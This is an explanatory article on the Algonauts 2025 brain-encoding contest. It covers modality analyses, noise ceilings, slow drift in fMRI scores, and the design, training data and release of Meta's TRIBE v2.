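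MedARC's results show that a modality's apparent value depends on what else the model includes. On season 6, its text-only network, Llama, scored 0.230 by itself, well below the 0.276 of its best multimodal network, Qwen2.5-Omni. But leaving out Llama lowered the full model's score from 0.304 to 0.290, the largest drop from removing any one network. Leaving out Qwen2.5-Omni lowered it only to 0.301, because the other four networks supplied most of the same information. Removing the speech network, Whisper, lowered the score by only 0.001, but Qwen2.5-Omni was still processing the soundtrack.

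### Where each modality predicts best

To map the modalities onto the brain, d'Ascoli and colleagues set two of the full TRIBE model's three streams to zero and scored its predictions from the remaining one. They repeated this for each modality and coloured every parcel by the modality that scored highest. The published maps show only the first participant.

- Audio did best around the temporal gyrus, on the side of the brain, where the auditory cortex lies.
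- Video did best in the occipital cortex at the back of the brain, which handles vision, and in parts of the parietal cortex above it.
- Text did best in large parts of the parietal and prefrontal lobes.

d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest that text leads in those higher areas because it carries the most information about meaning.

A second map compares the full model with the best of the three single-modality models in each parcel. The full model did better almost everywhere. Its largest gains, up to 30%, were in association areas, which combine information from several sources. These included the prefrontal cortex and the region where the parietal, occipital and temporal lobes meet.

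The exception was the primary visual cortex, where the video-only model did better than the full one. d'Ascoli and colleagues note that this area responds very specifically to visual features, so sound and text add little information about its activity. That doesn't explain why adding them made the predictions worse. One possibility is that the full model shared its weights among three input streams and 1,000 parcels that respond to different inputs. Modality dropout may also have contributed, since it often masked the video during the full model's training, while the video-only model always received it.

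For TRIBE v2, d'Ascoli and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same four people and found much the same pattern. Audio was the best single modality near the auditory cortex, video in the occipital and parietal cortices, and text in the language areas and much of the prefrontal lobe. The largest gains over the best single modality now reached 50%, near the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes. Gains in the prefrontal cortex were smaller.

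The rise from 30% to 50% could come from the finer resolution of the predictions rather than from a better combination of the modalities. TRIBE v2 predicts activity at 20,484 points on the cortex instead of 1,000 parcels, and the maximum over many small areas tends to be higher than the maximum over a few large ones. The second analysis is also weak evidence about whether other brains have the same map, because the recordings come from the same people. The four people differed from one another in detail.

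Gocke and colleagues made a similar map with MIRAGE by removing one modality at a time and finding which removal lowered prediction accuracy most in each parcel. Vision mattered most at the back of the brain, audio around the auditory cortex, and text in the language areas of the temporal and frontal lobes. Parcels where no modality clearly mattered most clustered in association areas such as the temporoparietal junction. This method understates the effect of removing a modality because Qwen3-Omni has already mixed pictures, sound and words, so the two remaining streams still contain traces of the removed one.

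### Does a gain show that a region integrates the senses?

d'Ascoli and colleagues take the gains as evidence that TRIBE captures interactions between modalities, and in the TRIBE v2 paper they treat the overlap of modalities on the map as a measure of multisensory integration. But a region can gain from added inputs without integrating anything. In the strict sense, integration means that the response to a sight and a sound together differs from the sum of the responses to each.

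Suppose that a parcel contains two separate groups of neurons, one responding only to sights and the other only to sounds. The two groups contribute equally to the parcel's signal, and their activity is uncorrelated. If each contribution has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of *n*, the best possible correlations are

$$r_{\text{video}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2+n}}, \qquad r_{\text{video+audio}} = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{2+n}}$$

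Adding audio raises the correlation in this parcel by a factor of √2, or 41%, however noisy the recording is, even though no neuron in it combines sight and sound. That exceeds the largest gain in the first TRIBE paper. Real parcels quite plausibly mix neurons that respond to sight with neurons that respond to sound, because each parcel averages the signal from many voxels. TRIBE v2's finer grid makes such mixtures less likely but can't rule them out, since a single voxel still contains many neurons.

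Films create another problem, because their pictures, sounds and words are correlated. When a character speaks, her face is usually on screen. If the video embedding represents her face poorly, her voice can help the model predict the response of a purely visual region. Modality dropout trains TRIBE to make such substitutions. This may be why d'Ascoli and colleagues' maps show audio and video together in the visual cortex.

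Another reason for caution about the TRIBE v2 map is that it shows text and audio together in parts of the ventricles. These fluid-filled cavities contain no neurons that could integrate the two, so the predictable signal there must have another source, perhaps blood vessels or neighbouring tissue.

A better test would compare the full model with one that processes each of the same three streams in its own nonlinear network and can only add up the results. If the full model predicted a region better, and both had the same temporal context, the region's response would be more than a sum of the separate effects of those embeddings. Without the nonlinear networks, the full model's extra accuracy could come from nonlinear processing within one modality. The comparison is necessary because a model can benefit from several inputs just by adding up their effects. MedARC's model did better with all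 five of its networks than with the best one alone, even though it can only add up their contributions.

### Longer text context

d'Ascoli and colleagues also varied how many preceding words Llama receives with each word, using a version of TRIBE that had only text. The score kept rising up to 1,024 words, the longest context they tried, with no plateau. They conclude that TRIBE captures meaning far beyond the level of the sentence.

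This context is TRIBE's only source of information from more than a few minutes earlier, because the transformer's window lasts 149 seconds. Schad and colleagues also got significantly better predictions when they gave their language network the whole transcript instead of a sliding window. Most of the improvement was in the default mode network. They attribute this to scene changes, lasting moods and the structure of the story.

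More context did not always help. Eren and colleagues added the transcripts of previous episodes, hoping to improve their weak predictions in the prefrontal cortex, but gained only a little. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues, using a smaller set of training films, varied the context of their multimodal networks between 10 and 40 seconds, and the effect differed between networks. One version of InternVL3 scored 0.233 on season 6 with 20 seconds and 0.205 with 40. The larger Qwen2.5-Omni network rose from 0.246 with 10 seconds to 0.253 with 40, with a dip at 20.

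It is also unclear what information TRIBE uses from the older words. It may use the plot, or just which characters are around or what kind of scene is under way. Scrambling the order of the older words would help distinguish these possibilities, because it would destroy most of the plot but keep the names and topics.

### More recordings

TRIBE's score rose as d'Ascoli and colleagues trained it on more recording sessions. They describe a strong upward trend that has not reached a plateau, but Scotti and Tripathy called the same curve "sub-linear and plateauing".

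The TRIBE v2 paper suggests how both descriptions can fit. There, d'Ascoli and colleagues report that the score grows log-linearly with the hours of recordings per person, again without a plateau. Log-linear growth means that each doubling of the data adds the same amount to the score. Here is an invented example in which every doubling adds 0.02:

| Hours per person | Score | Gain from the last doubling | Gain per added hour |
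|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.23 | | |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.0050 |
| 16 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.0025 |
| 32 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.0013 |
| 64 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| 128 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

The values in the third column never shrink, so there is no plateau. The scores form a straight line when plotted with the hours on a logarithmic axis. But each time the hours double, an added hour raises the score half as much, so on an ordinary axis the curve keeps getting flatter.

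"Plateauing" is still too strong if it means that the score is approaching a limit, because logarithmic growth has none. Noise in the recordings does cap the correlation that any model can reach, so the growth must eventually level off, but data from 65 hours of film cannot show where.

Scotti and Tripathy also point out that the curve is not the clean power law known from large language models, in which each doubling of the data cuts the reducible part of the error by the same fraction. d'Ascoli and colleagues, though, say their log-linear growth mirrors such laws. The two shapes differ, but they can look nearly the same over a few doublings.

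For anyone planning a new study, how much scanning time each gain requires matters more than what the curve is called. In the invented example, gaining another 0.02 takes 64 more hours in the scanner for each person, doubling the total recording time.

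## What does a score of 0.21 mean?

TRIBE's winning score of 0.21 is a correlation, and squaring a correlation gives the share of the signal's variance that a prediction can account for. Since 0.2146 squared is 0.046, TRIBE accounted for about 5% of the variance in a typical parcel on the six new films. Much of the other 95% is noise unrelated to the film, so no model could get near the maximum score of 1 on these recordings.

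### Why a perfect model would not score 1

When a person watches the same scene twice, the scanner records a different signal each time. The Decoder, a technology news site, mentions heartbeat and head movement as sources of noise in its article on TRIBE v2. Bui and colleagues also list differences in blood flow and changes in what the viewer is thinking. An encoding model receives only the film, so at best it can predict the part of the response that the film causes every time.

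*Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* (Schoppe, Harper and colleagues, 2016) explains why noise in the recordings makes a raw correlation hard to interpret. A correlation of 0.5 could come from an excellent model of noisy recordings or a poor model of clean ones. To tell these apart, researchers estimate the noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect model could reach, and divide the score by it. The result is a normalised correlation, which is 1 for a perfect model.

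### Estimating the ceiling from two viewings

The participants saw *Life* and *Hidden Figures* twice, which makes an estimate possible. Suppose that a parcel's signal in each viewing is the same film-driven response *s* plus new noise:

$$m_1 = s + n_1, \qquad m_2 = s + n_2$$

Let *S* be the variance of the response and *N* the variance of the noise. If the noise in one viewing is unrelated to the response and to the noise in the other viewing, the two recordings have only *s* in common. The correlation between them is then

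$$\rho = \frac{S}{S+N}$$

This repeat correlation is also the share of the variance in a single recording that the film causes. If ρ is 0.2, the film causes 20% of the variance and the other 80% is noise.

A perfect model would predict *s* exactly. Its correlation with a single viewing would be

$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{S\,(S+N)}} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

which is 0.45 when ρ is 0.2. The ceiling is higher than the repeat correlation because only one of the two series contains noise, as *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) explains in a similar derivation.

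Researchers can raise the ceiling by averaging the two viewings before they compare them with the prediction. This leaves *s* unchanged and halves the variance of the noise, so the ceiling becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{S}{S+N/2}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+1/\rho}}$$

d'Ascoli and colleagues use this formula for TRIBE and cite Schoppe and colleagues for it. When ρ is 0.2, it gives √(2/6), or 0.58. With more viewings, the ceiling keeps rising:

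| Viewings averaged | Ceiling when ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.85 |

A raw score therefore means little unless we know how many viewings were averaged to make the recording. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of language models and the brain, compared its predictions with the average of ten responses to the same test story. The same model would get a much higher raw score on such data than on the Algonauts recordings.

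### From 0.31 to 0.54

TRIBE's score on held-out training material was 0.31. Dividing this by 0.58 gives 0.54, the average normalised correlation that d'Ascoli and colleagues report.

However, the 0.58 is the ceiling for an average of two viewings, and the 0.31 appears to come mostly from single viewings. In the TRIBE v2 paper, d'Ascoli and colleagues define the encoding score as the correlation between predicted and recorded responses across all held-out images. Most of the held-out material was *Friends*, and the team could have averaged two viewings only for *Life* and *Hidden Figures*.

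For a single viewing, the ceiling is 0.45, so the normalised correlation is 0.31 / 0.45, or 0.69. Averaging two viewings would make the recording less noisy, raising the model's raw correlation to about 0.40 and the ceiling to 0.58. The normalised correlation would then be 0.40 / 0.58, which is also 0.69. Dividing a single-viewing score by a two-viewing ceiling makes the model look worse than it is.

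### Is that 54% of the explainable variance?

d'Ascoli and colleagues write that a normalised correlation of 0.54 means TRIBE captures 54% of the explainable variance, the part of the signal's variance that the film causes. This is a mistake, because the share of variance depends on the square of the correlation. Schoppe and colleagues say explicitly that the squared value is the one to read as a percentage of explainable variance. The square of 0.54 is 0.29, so the share would be 29%.

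Other researchers do square their figures. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) divides the variance a model explains by the square of the noise ceiling. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) squares each voxel's correlation before correcting for noise.

The two problems with the 54% figure pull in opposite directions:

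| What the 0.31 was measured against | Ceiling | Normalised correlation | Share of explainable variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two viewings | 0.58 | 0.54 | 29% |
| One viewing | 0.45 | 0.69 | 48% |

If the score comes from single viewings, TRIBE captured about half of the explainable variance, and the published figure is nearly right by accident. Some form of the claim may remain in the 2026 conference version. A third-party online summary of that version gives the share as "about half", though the conference abstract doesn't mention explainable variance.

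Both percentages are approximate because they come from squaring the average correlation across parcels. If half the parcels had a normalised correlation of 0.34 and the other half 0.74, the average would be 0.54, which squares to 0.29, but the average of the squares would be 0.33. To get the share right, researchers have to square each parcel's value before averaging.

We can't make the same correction for the winning score of 0.21 because the organisers have not released the brain responses to the six new films, and Bui and colleagues note that the dataset has no repeated viewings set aside for testing. If the recordings for the new films were as noisy as in the example, with a repeat correlation of 0.2, TRIBE would have captured about 23% of the explainable variance. The true figure could be quite different, since a silent comedy may produce weaker responses than *Friends*.

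### How reliable is the ceiling?

The calculation assumes that the film causes the same response both times. But a viewer who already knows how a scene ends may respond to it differently. The repeat correlation then misses part of what the film caused the first time, and the estimated ceiling is too low.

Noise can also make the ceiling too high. The derivation assumes that the noise in the two viewings is unrelated, but some disturbances may follow a similar course in every recording, for example if the signal always falls as the scanner warms up. The calculation would count this shared noise as a response to the film. *The shuffle estimator for explainable variance in fMRI experiments* (2014) contains a related warning that slow, correlated noise is persistent in fMRI, and that ignoring it leads researchers to overestimate the explainable variance.

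Normalising is particularly unreliable in parcels that hardly respond to films, where it means dividing one small, uncertain number by another. *Mind the Gap* reports that some of its roughly 80,000 voxels had a normalised correlation above 1 because of random noise alone.

Researchers can also estimate a ceiling without repeated viewings. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* did this by correlating each person's responses with the average of everyone else's. The Algonauts organisers could do the same for the six new films, since all four participants watched them. But this method counts only what people's responses have in common. TRIBE could in principle exceed such a ceiling, because it has an output layer for each person that can also learn consistent individual differences.

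### Slow drift in the recordings

An fMRI signal also drifts up or down over several minutes, for reasons that may be unrelated to the film. Scaling each session to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one does not remove the drift, because a signal that rises during the session still rises after scaling. Researchers therefore usually estimate the slow trend and subtract it (detrending), or filter out slow changes.

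Two recent studies of brain responses to films used data with slow fluctuations filtered out. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) removed fluctuations slower than one cycle every 128 seconds. The cut-off in the data for *Neural network-based encoding in free-viewing fMRI with gaze-aware models* (2026) was 200 seconds. TRIBE's 149-second window is long enough to contain much of a fluctuation on this scale.

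According to d'Ascoli and colleagues, the Algonauts organisers did not detrend the challenge data, which would have removed drift from the recordings. In the TRIBE v2 paper, the researchers warn that a model with a long context window can use drift to raise its score in brain areas that are otherwise hard to predict. TRIBE v2's scores fell significantly when they detrended its recordings, but they kept the step because they think the lower scores better reflect how well the model works in later uses.

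A model can predict drift from a film only if the drift tends to follow the same course in each recording and the film gives some clue to how much time has passed. The theme song of *Friends* could be such a clue. The participants watched each episode in segments of about 12 minutes, so the song came near the start of a recording. If a parcel's signal usually fell during a recording, a model could learn to predict high values around the song, even if the parcel didn't respond to music.

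Here is an invented example of how much this could matter. Suppose that drift makes up 10% of a parcel's variance, and that a model's predictions correlate with the rest of the signal at only 0.15. If the model also learns to predict the drift with a correlation of 0.5, its overall correlation becomes

$$\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.15^2 + 0.1 \times 0.5^2} \approx 0.21$$

The score rises from 0.15 to 0.21, although the model has learned nothing more about how the brain responds to films.

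How much drift contributed to TRIBE's score is unknown. d'Ascoli and colleagues do not say how much detrending lowered the scores, and they say drift was especially noticeable in two other datasets, one of silent video clips and one of spoken stories. A lower score after detrending also does not prove that the whole difference was spurious. If a sad scene changes a viewer's brain activity for several minutes, detrending can remove some of that real response.

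### Does drift change the ranking?

Drift does not invalidate TRIBE's win. Every team trained on the same recordings, and the organisers scored all entries against the same withheld ones. TRIBE's closest rivals also used long stretches of film. MedARC's convolution, for example, covers 67 seconds.

But the teams may not have benefited equally from predicting drift. TRIBE's lead was only 0.0050, and a small difference in how well two models did this could produce or hide a lead of that size. To find out, the organisers would have to detrend the withheld recordings and score the submitted predictions again. Teams can't do this because the scoring server gives them averages, not the underlying signals.

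Drift also makes it harder to tell which parts of the models mattered. MedARC's model did better with a wider convolution, and TRIBE did worse without its transformer. Both parts let a model use longer context, which may help it predict responses that depend on the story so far, but may also help it predict drift. Repeating these tests on detrended data would show how much of each gain remains.

### Does good prediction explain anything?

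Even a score close to the noise ceiling would not explain how the brain produces its responses. Gifford and colleagues accept that predicting responses is not the same as explaining them, but they expect better prediction to lead to better explanations.

Gifford and colleagues argue partly that a good explanation should make successful predictions, so a contest can help decide between competing theories. Comparing models can also reveal which properties make a model successful and suggest new hypotheses about the brain. This is most useful with large, complex recordings, where researchers may struggle to form a hypothesis from theory alone. A good model can also produce noise-free estimates of brain responses to any number of films or pictures. Researchers can search these estimates quickly and cheaply for new effects, then check in real brains whether those effects hold. Gifford and colleagues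 consider this check necessary for an explanation.

d'Ascoli and colleagues give prediction a larger role. In the July 2025 paper, they write that "epistemology is ordered", by which they mean that scientific insights are most legitimate when they come from the model that predicts best. They conclude that first place in the contest gives their approach scientific credit.

If a model predicts a region's activity badly, we are unlikely to learn much about that region from the model's inner workings. That is a good reason to prefer insights from accurate models, but it doesn't justify ranking explanations by small differences in score. TRIBE and MedARC's linear model finished 0.0061 apart, and they suggest quite different accounts of how the brain data relate to the film. TRIBE also seems to have gained more than its whole margin of victory from averaging 1,000 models, which cancels errors but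 adds no new idea about the brain.

Drift is an even clearer counterexample. When recordings contain drift, a model that predicts it will score higher than an otherwise identical model that does not, but it is no better an account of how people understand films. D'Ascoli and colleagues detrended the data for TRIBE v2, accepting a lower score in return for a more meaningful one.

The newspaper The Goan gave the opposing view in the headline of a May 2026 comment on TRIBE v2, *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*. Research on neural networks as brain models gives this view some support. Caucheteux and King found that even untrained language networks, with random weights, predicted brain responses better than chance. Such a network has learned nothing about language, so predicting the brain above chance is not enough to show that a network processes language as people do.

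The problem can arise with the Algonauts data, as it does for MultiFlow, a generative model by Bui and colleagues. MultiFlow can produce a range of possible brain responses to each film, and on *Friends* season 6 the width of this range closely matched how far the real signal was from the predictions. Bui and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that the model had learned how much a person's response naturally varies, because the range could just as well reflect what the model failed to learn from limited data. They would need repeated viewings to tell the two apart.

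### Four people, 1,000 parcels and passive viewing

The first TRIBE study had only four participants, so its results provide little evidence about how brain responses vary across a population. d'Ascoli and colleagues describe studying a larger group as an important next step.

Bui and colleagues tested how well such models predict a new person's responses. They trained each model on three of the four people and predicted the fourth person's responses with the average of the other three output layers. MultiFlow scored between 0.24 and 0.25, depending on who was left out, compared with 0.32 on *Friends* season 7 when it had trained on all four. Their retrained version of TRIBE scored between 0.12 and 0.17, compared with 0.27. The two tests used different material, so these drops only roughly show how much accuracy is lost on a new person. The new-person test included *Hidden Figures* and *Life*,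 which are also in the usual training set. The models may therefore have already learned from the other three people's responses to the same films, which would make the test easier than predicting a new person's response to a new film.

Each of the 1,000 parcels averages many voxels, which loses detail but also removes some noise and so tends to raise the ceiling. A score of 0.21 for parcels is therefore not equivalent to 0.21 for single voxels. The parcels also cover only the cortex, although d'Ascoli and colleagues describe TRIBE as a model of whole-brain responses. The model makes no predictions for deeper structures such as the hippocampus, which is important for memory.

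Finally, the participants only watched and listened. They had no decisions to make and no task to carry out. d'Ascoli and colleagues list behaviour, memory and decisions as missing from the first model. In the TRIBE v2 paper, they call treating the brain as a passive observer a more fundamental limitation than leaving out senses such as smell and balance. A high score on films is therefore little evidence of how well the same approach would predict brain activity when people are choosing what to do next.

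## How did the winning design become TRIBE v2?

TRIBE v2 has a narrower transformer than the contest model. It predicts activity at 20,484 points on the cortex instead of 1,000 parcels, and it can predict an average viewer's response. Meta's team trained it on more varied recordings from 25 people and tested it on 695 others.

In the July 2025 paper, d'Ascoli and colleagues listed the coarse parcels and the small number of participants among the first model's limitations. They changed both in v2, but two other limitations remain. The model still learns only from fMRI and still treats people as passive viewers and listeners.

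### From July 2025 to May 2026

The two models' papers overlap in time:

- **July 2025:** Meta's team posts its report on the first TRIBE and wins the contest.
- **26 March 2026:** Meta releases TRIBE v2 together with a paper.
- **2026:** The ICLR conference publishes the revised paper on the first TRIBE.
- **May 2026:** The v2 paper appears on a preprint server.

The v2 paper is inconsistent about which model won. In the caption of its leaderboard table, d'Ascoli and colleagues credit TRIBE v2 with first place in Algonauts 2025, but in the text they credit an earlier version, TRIBE v1. The text is right, because the contest ended eight months before v2 came out and the scores in the table exactly match those in the July 2025 report. The team reports no contest score for v2, which doesn't predict the 1,000 parcels that the contest used.

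### What stayed and what changed

TRIBE v2 uses the same three frozen networks for text, audio and video and still divides the film into half-second steps. Llama still receives each word with the 1,024 words before it. The transformer again has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and modality dropout still hides whole streams during training.

The paper gives the smaller embedding sizes that also appear in the July 2025 report, but the released model uses the larger ones. *TRIBE v2 — Rust Edition*, eugenehp's conversion of Meta's weights to the Rust programming language, lists 3,072 numbers for a Llama embedding and 1,408 for a V-JEPA 2 embedding. These sizes establish which versions of the two networks the team used, at least for v2.

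| | First TRIBE | TRIBE v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted locations | 1,000 parcels of cortex | 20,484 points on the cortex, or 8,802 voxels below it |
| People in the training data | 4 | 25 |
| Numbers per modality at each step | 1,024 | 384 |
| Width of the transformer | 3,072 | 1,152 |
| Time between predictions | 1.49 seconds | 1 second |
| Length of a window | 149 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Base chance of hiding each modality | 0.2 | 0.3 |
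| Loss | Squared error, plus three others in the ensemble | Squared error |
| Prediction for a new person | None | Through an "unseen subject" layer |

The contest entry averaged 1,000 models with varying settings and four losses. For v2, d'Ascoli and colleagues describe a single model with one loss. A single model is much easier to share and run, but it lacks whatever accuracy an ensemble would have added.

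Because of the higher rate of modality dropout, v2 usually trains on incomplete input. If the program draws again whenever it would hide all three streams, v2 receives all of them about 35% of the time, compared with 52% at the old rate.

TRIBE v2 also keeps the first model's five-second shift between the film and the brain recordings.

### More locations, fewer shared weights

The 20,484 points come from fsaverage5, a standard mesh of the cortical surface with 10,242 points in each hemisphere. Using the same mesh for everyone lets researchers compare the same location across people. The team got the signal at each point by sampling the recording within 3 millimetres of it, halfway through the thickness of the cortex. Some points lie on the medial wall, the part of the mesh where the hemispheres join and there is no cortex.

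The 8,802 voxels cover eight regions deeper in the brain, including the hippocampus, the amygdala, the thalamus and the fluid-filled lateral ventricles. The paper implies that the cortex and the deeper structures have separate output layers. The released model predicts only activity in the cortex.

TRIBE v2 has a smaller transformer than the original model but a larger output. The transformer's width fell from 3,072 to 1,152, which makes each layer about seven times smaller because the number of weights rises with the square of the width. By the usual count of 12 × width² weights per layer, the eight layers have about 127 million in total.

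A person's output layer now has about 23.6 million weights for the cortex (1,152 × 20,484), up from about 3 million in the first model. If all 25 people in the training data have a full layer, as the paper implies, their layers add up to 590 million weights, more than four times as many as the transformer has. In the first TRIBE, all four people shared almost 99% of the weights.

D'Ascoli and colleagues don't explain why they made the model narrower, but the output layers are a likely reason. At the old width of 3,072, each person's output layer would have needed 63 million weights, and 25 such layers would have needed almost 1.6 billion.

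The released model differs from this description in having an extra stage between the transformer and the output, which eugenehp lists as a "low-rank head" of 2,048 numbers. A low-rank stage normally compresses the data, but this one doesn't, because it outputs more numbers than the 1,152 it takes in. It also makes the output layer larger than 23.6 million weights.

### One prediction per second

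The datasets for v2 use different intervals between brain images, so the team converted all of them to one value per second by linear interpolation, which means drawing a straight line between neighbouring images and reading off the value in between. In the *Friends* recordings, images come at 0, 1.49, 2.98 seconds and so on, so the value at 2 seconds is about 66% of the second image plus 34% of the third.

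Interpolation adds no information about what happened between images, so v2's one-second outputs are no sharper in time than the first model's 1.49-second outputs. The team also removed slow drift from the recordings.

A window still contains 100 brain images, but they are now one second apart, so the transformer receives 100 seconds of film instead of 149. The final pooling averages two half-second time steps for each prediction.

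### Trained on 25 people, tested on 695

The team used eight existing datasets. They trained on the four that had many hours of recordings from each of a few participants. They kept the other four, which had many participants but little recording for each, for testing.

| Dataset | Use | People | Hours | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod | Training | 4 | 269 | *Friends* and four films |
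| LeBel 2023 | Training | 8 | 86 | Stories from *The Moth* podcast |
| BOLD Moments | Training | 10 | 62 | Three-second video clips without speech |
| Wen 2017 | Training | 3 | 35 | Silent video clips |
| Narratives | Testing | 433, with the next dataset | 326, with the next dataset | Spoken stories |
| Le Petit Prince | Testing | Counted above | Counted above | *The Little Prince*, read aloud in several languages |
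| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database | Testing | 86 | 338, with the next dataset | One of ten full-length films |
| Human Connectome Project | Testing | 176 | Counted above | Film, in a stronger 7-tesla scanner |
| **Training total** | | **25** | **452** | |
| **Testing total** | | **695** | **664** | |

The training hours come from *fmri-dascoli_2026-tribe_v2*, the description of v2 in BERG, a toolkit that collects encoding models. D'Ascoli and colleagues give slightly lower figures in the text of their paper, totaling 446 hours. They also list 167 people for the Human Connectome Project in one place, but their total of 262 for the two film datasets requires 176, so the digits were probably swapped.

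People in the training data spent an average of 18 hours in the scanner, while those in the test data spent less than one. d'Ascoli and colleagues say they divided the datasets this way because earlier research suggests that models learn better from many hours of data from a few people, and because measuring the average response reliably requires many people.

The first TRIBE was trained on missing input mainly through modality dropout, which hid part of a film that the viewer had seen and heard in full. The training data for v2 also include recordings of people who heard a story with nothing to watch, or watched clips with no sound. Contest material still makes up most of the data, since the four people from the first model supply 60% of the training hours.

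Several descriptions of v2 misstate how many people are in its training data. The Decoder, in *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images, sounds*, reports that Meta trained v2 on more than 1,000 hours of recordings from 720 people. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026), a study that used the released model, gives more than 700. BERG's description gives 25 in one paragraph and 720 in another.

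Meta's own wording makes this mistake easy to make. In their abstract, d'Ascoli and colleagues describe a "unified dataset" of 720 people without separating training from testing. Meta's release announcement, *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), compares the four people used to train the first model with "more than 700 healthy volunteers" for v2, although v2 was trained on data from 25 people.

Only 25 of the 720 people were in v2's training data, so recordings from the other 695 can test whether the model works on new people. Good predictions for people it had trained on would be weak evidence of that. However, the model's representation of a typical brain is based on just those 25 people.

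### The "unseen subject" layer

The first TRIBE had no output layer for new people, so Bui and colleagues had to average the other participants' layers to predict a new person's responses. TRIBE v2 has a separate layer for new people, which the team trained along with the rest of the model.

During training, the model normally sends the transformer's output through the layer for the person whose recording it is predicting. With a probability of 10%, it uses the shared "unseen subject" layer instead. The shared layer therefore learns to predict recordings from all 25 people without any input identifying the person. The team calls this subject dropout, by analogy with modality dropout.

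The squared-error loss pushes such a layer towards the average response. Suppose that three people watch the same scene, and their signals at one point on the cortex are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1. The layer has to give one answer, *p*, for all three, and the total error is

$$(0.2-p)^2 + (0.5-p)^2 + (1.1-p)^2$$

The error is smallest, at 0.42, when *p* is the mean, 0.6. Predicting the middle person's value, 0.5, would give an error of 0.45. Much of what differs between people, including the noise in each recording, cancels out in the mean. This layer's output is best understood as an estimate of a group average, though researchers can compare it with one new person's recording.

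The average covers different people for different material. Only the four Courtois NeuroMod participants watched films with dialogue, so the layer learned about such films from them alone. It learned about podcasts from eight other people. The transformer and the layer combine all of this into one model, but no participant both watched *Friends* and listened to *The Moth* for these datasets.

d'Ascoli and colleagues leave one detail unexplained. The transformer also receives a subject embedding, which identifies the person. Bypassing the output layer would not hide the person's identity unless the team also removed or replaced this embedding. They write that the model has to manage without information about the subject, so they presumably did.

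### Fine-tuning on new people

Researchers can also adapt v2 to a new person by fine-tuning it on recordings of that person's brain activity. d'Ascoli and colleagues give each new person a separate output layer and train the model for one pass through the new data. They keep the earlier training settings and update all the weights, including the transformer's, except those of the pretrained text, audio and video networks, which stay frozen.

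The simplest way to start would be to give every new person a copy of the average output layer, but the model would soon become too large. Each copy has 23.6 million weights, so the output layers for the 176 people from the Human Connectome Project would alone need about 4.2 billion.

To save space, the team splits the average layer into two smaller tables of weights. The full layer *L* has 1,152 rows, one for each number that comes out of the transformer, and 20,484 columns, one for each point on the cortex. A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds two thinner tables whose product is as close as possible to the original:

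$$L_{1152 \times 20484} \;\approx\; A_{1152 \times 128}\; B_{128 \times 20484}$$

Table *A* reduces the 1,152 numbers to 128 mixtures of them, and table *B* turns those mixtures into a prediction for each point. Everyone shares *A*, and each new person gets their own copy of *B* to adjust.

| | Weights |
|---|---|
| Full output layer, per person | 1,152 × 20,484 = 23,597,568 |
| Table *B*, per person | 128 × 20,484 = 2,621,952 |
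| Table *A*, shared by everyone | 1,152 × 128 = 147,456 |

The weights per person fall by a factor of nine, from 23.6 million to 2.6 million. For 176 people, the total drops from 4.2 billion to about 460 million.

The drawback is that people can differ in the model only in how the 128 mixtures affect each point on their cortex. If someone's brain responded to a combination that the mixtures leave out, adjusting *B* could not capture that response, though changing *A* or the transformer might.

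The smaller table may also help prevent overfitting, although d'Ascoli and colleagues mention only its size. An hour of recording gives 3,600 values for each point on the cortex. With that much data, fitting 128 personal weights is much less likely to overfit than fitting 1,152, especially since consecutive values are similar.

### Where does "70x" come from?

Meta advertises v2 as having "a 70x resolution increase as compared to similar models". The announcement neither names these models nor gives the calculation, and the numbers in the paper don't produce 70:

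| Comparison with the first model's 1,000 parcels | Increase |
|---|---|
| 20,484 points on the cortex | 20 times |
| 20,484 points plus 8,802 deeper voxels | 29 times |
| 70,000 voxels, as reported by The Decoder | 70 times |

The figure most likely comes from the last row. The Decoder writes that v2 predicts 70,000 voxels and the first model 1,000, and heise online's *Meta FAIR* also treats the 70-fold increase as relative to the first TRIBE. But d'Ascoli and colleagues don't describe a 70,000-voxel output in their method, and the released model predicts 20,484 points, about 20 times as many as the first TRIBE.

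The comparison with "similar models" is also doubtful. Researchers had fitted encoding models to single voxels for years before TRIBE, as Huth and colleagues did in 2016. *Mind the Gap* modelled roughly 80,000 voxels, about four times as many locations as the released v2. The contest's 1,000 parcels were unusually coarse, so it is easy to show a large increase over them.

### The release and its licence

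Meta released the trained weights, the code, the paper and an interactive demo. According to the announcement, the weights and code are under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC, which lets people share and adapt them for non-commercial purposes if they give credit. The download page at first listed the licence as CC BY 4.0, which also allows commercial use. Meta corrected this on 27 March, the day after the release.

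Running the whole model also requires Llama-3.2-3B, and users have to request access to it separately. BERG recommends a graphics chip with at least 16 gigabytes of memory and warns that the model runs very slowly without one.

According to eugenehp, the download contains only the average output layer, not the layers for the 25 people in the training data. Users can therefore predict a typical response or fine-tune the model on their own recordings, but they cannot reproduce its predictions for a particular participant. Meta nonetheless describes v2 as a "digital twin", a term that usually means a model of one particular thing or person.

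Meta says it released v2 to advance neuroscience, use knowledge of the brain to build better AI, and speed up progress in treating neurological disorders. The first purpose is the closest to what v2 can do. A researcher could try out many versions of an experiment on the model and scan people only for the most promising one. In the announcement, Meta first promises tests of theories "without requiring human subjects", but later says only that researchers won't need them "in every experiment". d'Ascoli and colleagues propose using v2 to screen experiments in advance and to add statistical power to existing datasets.

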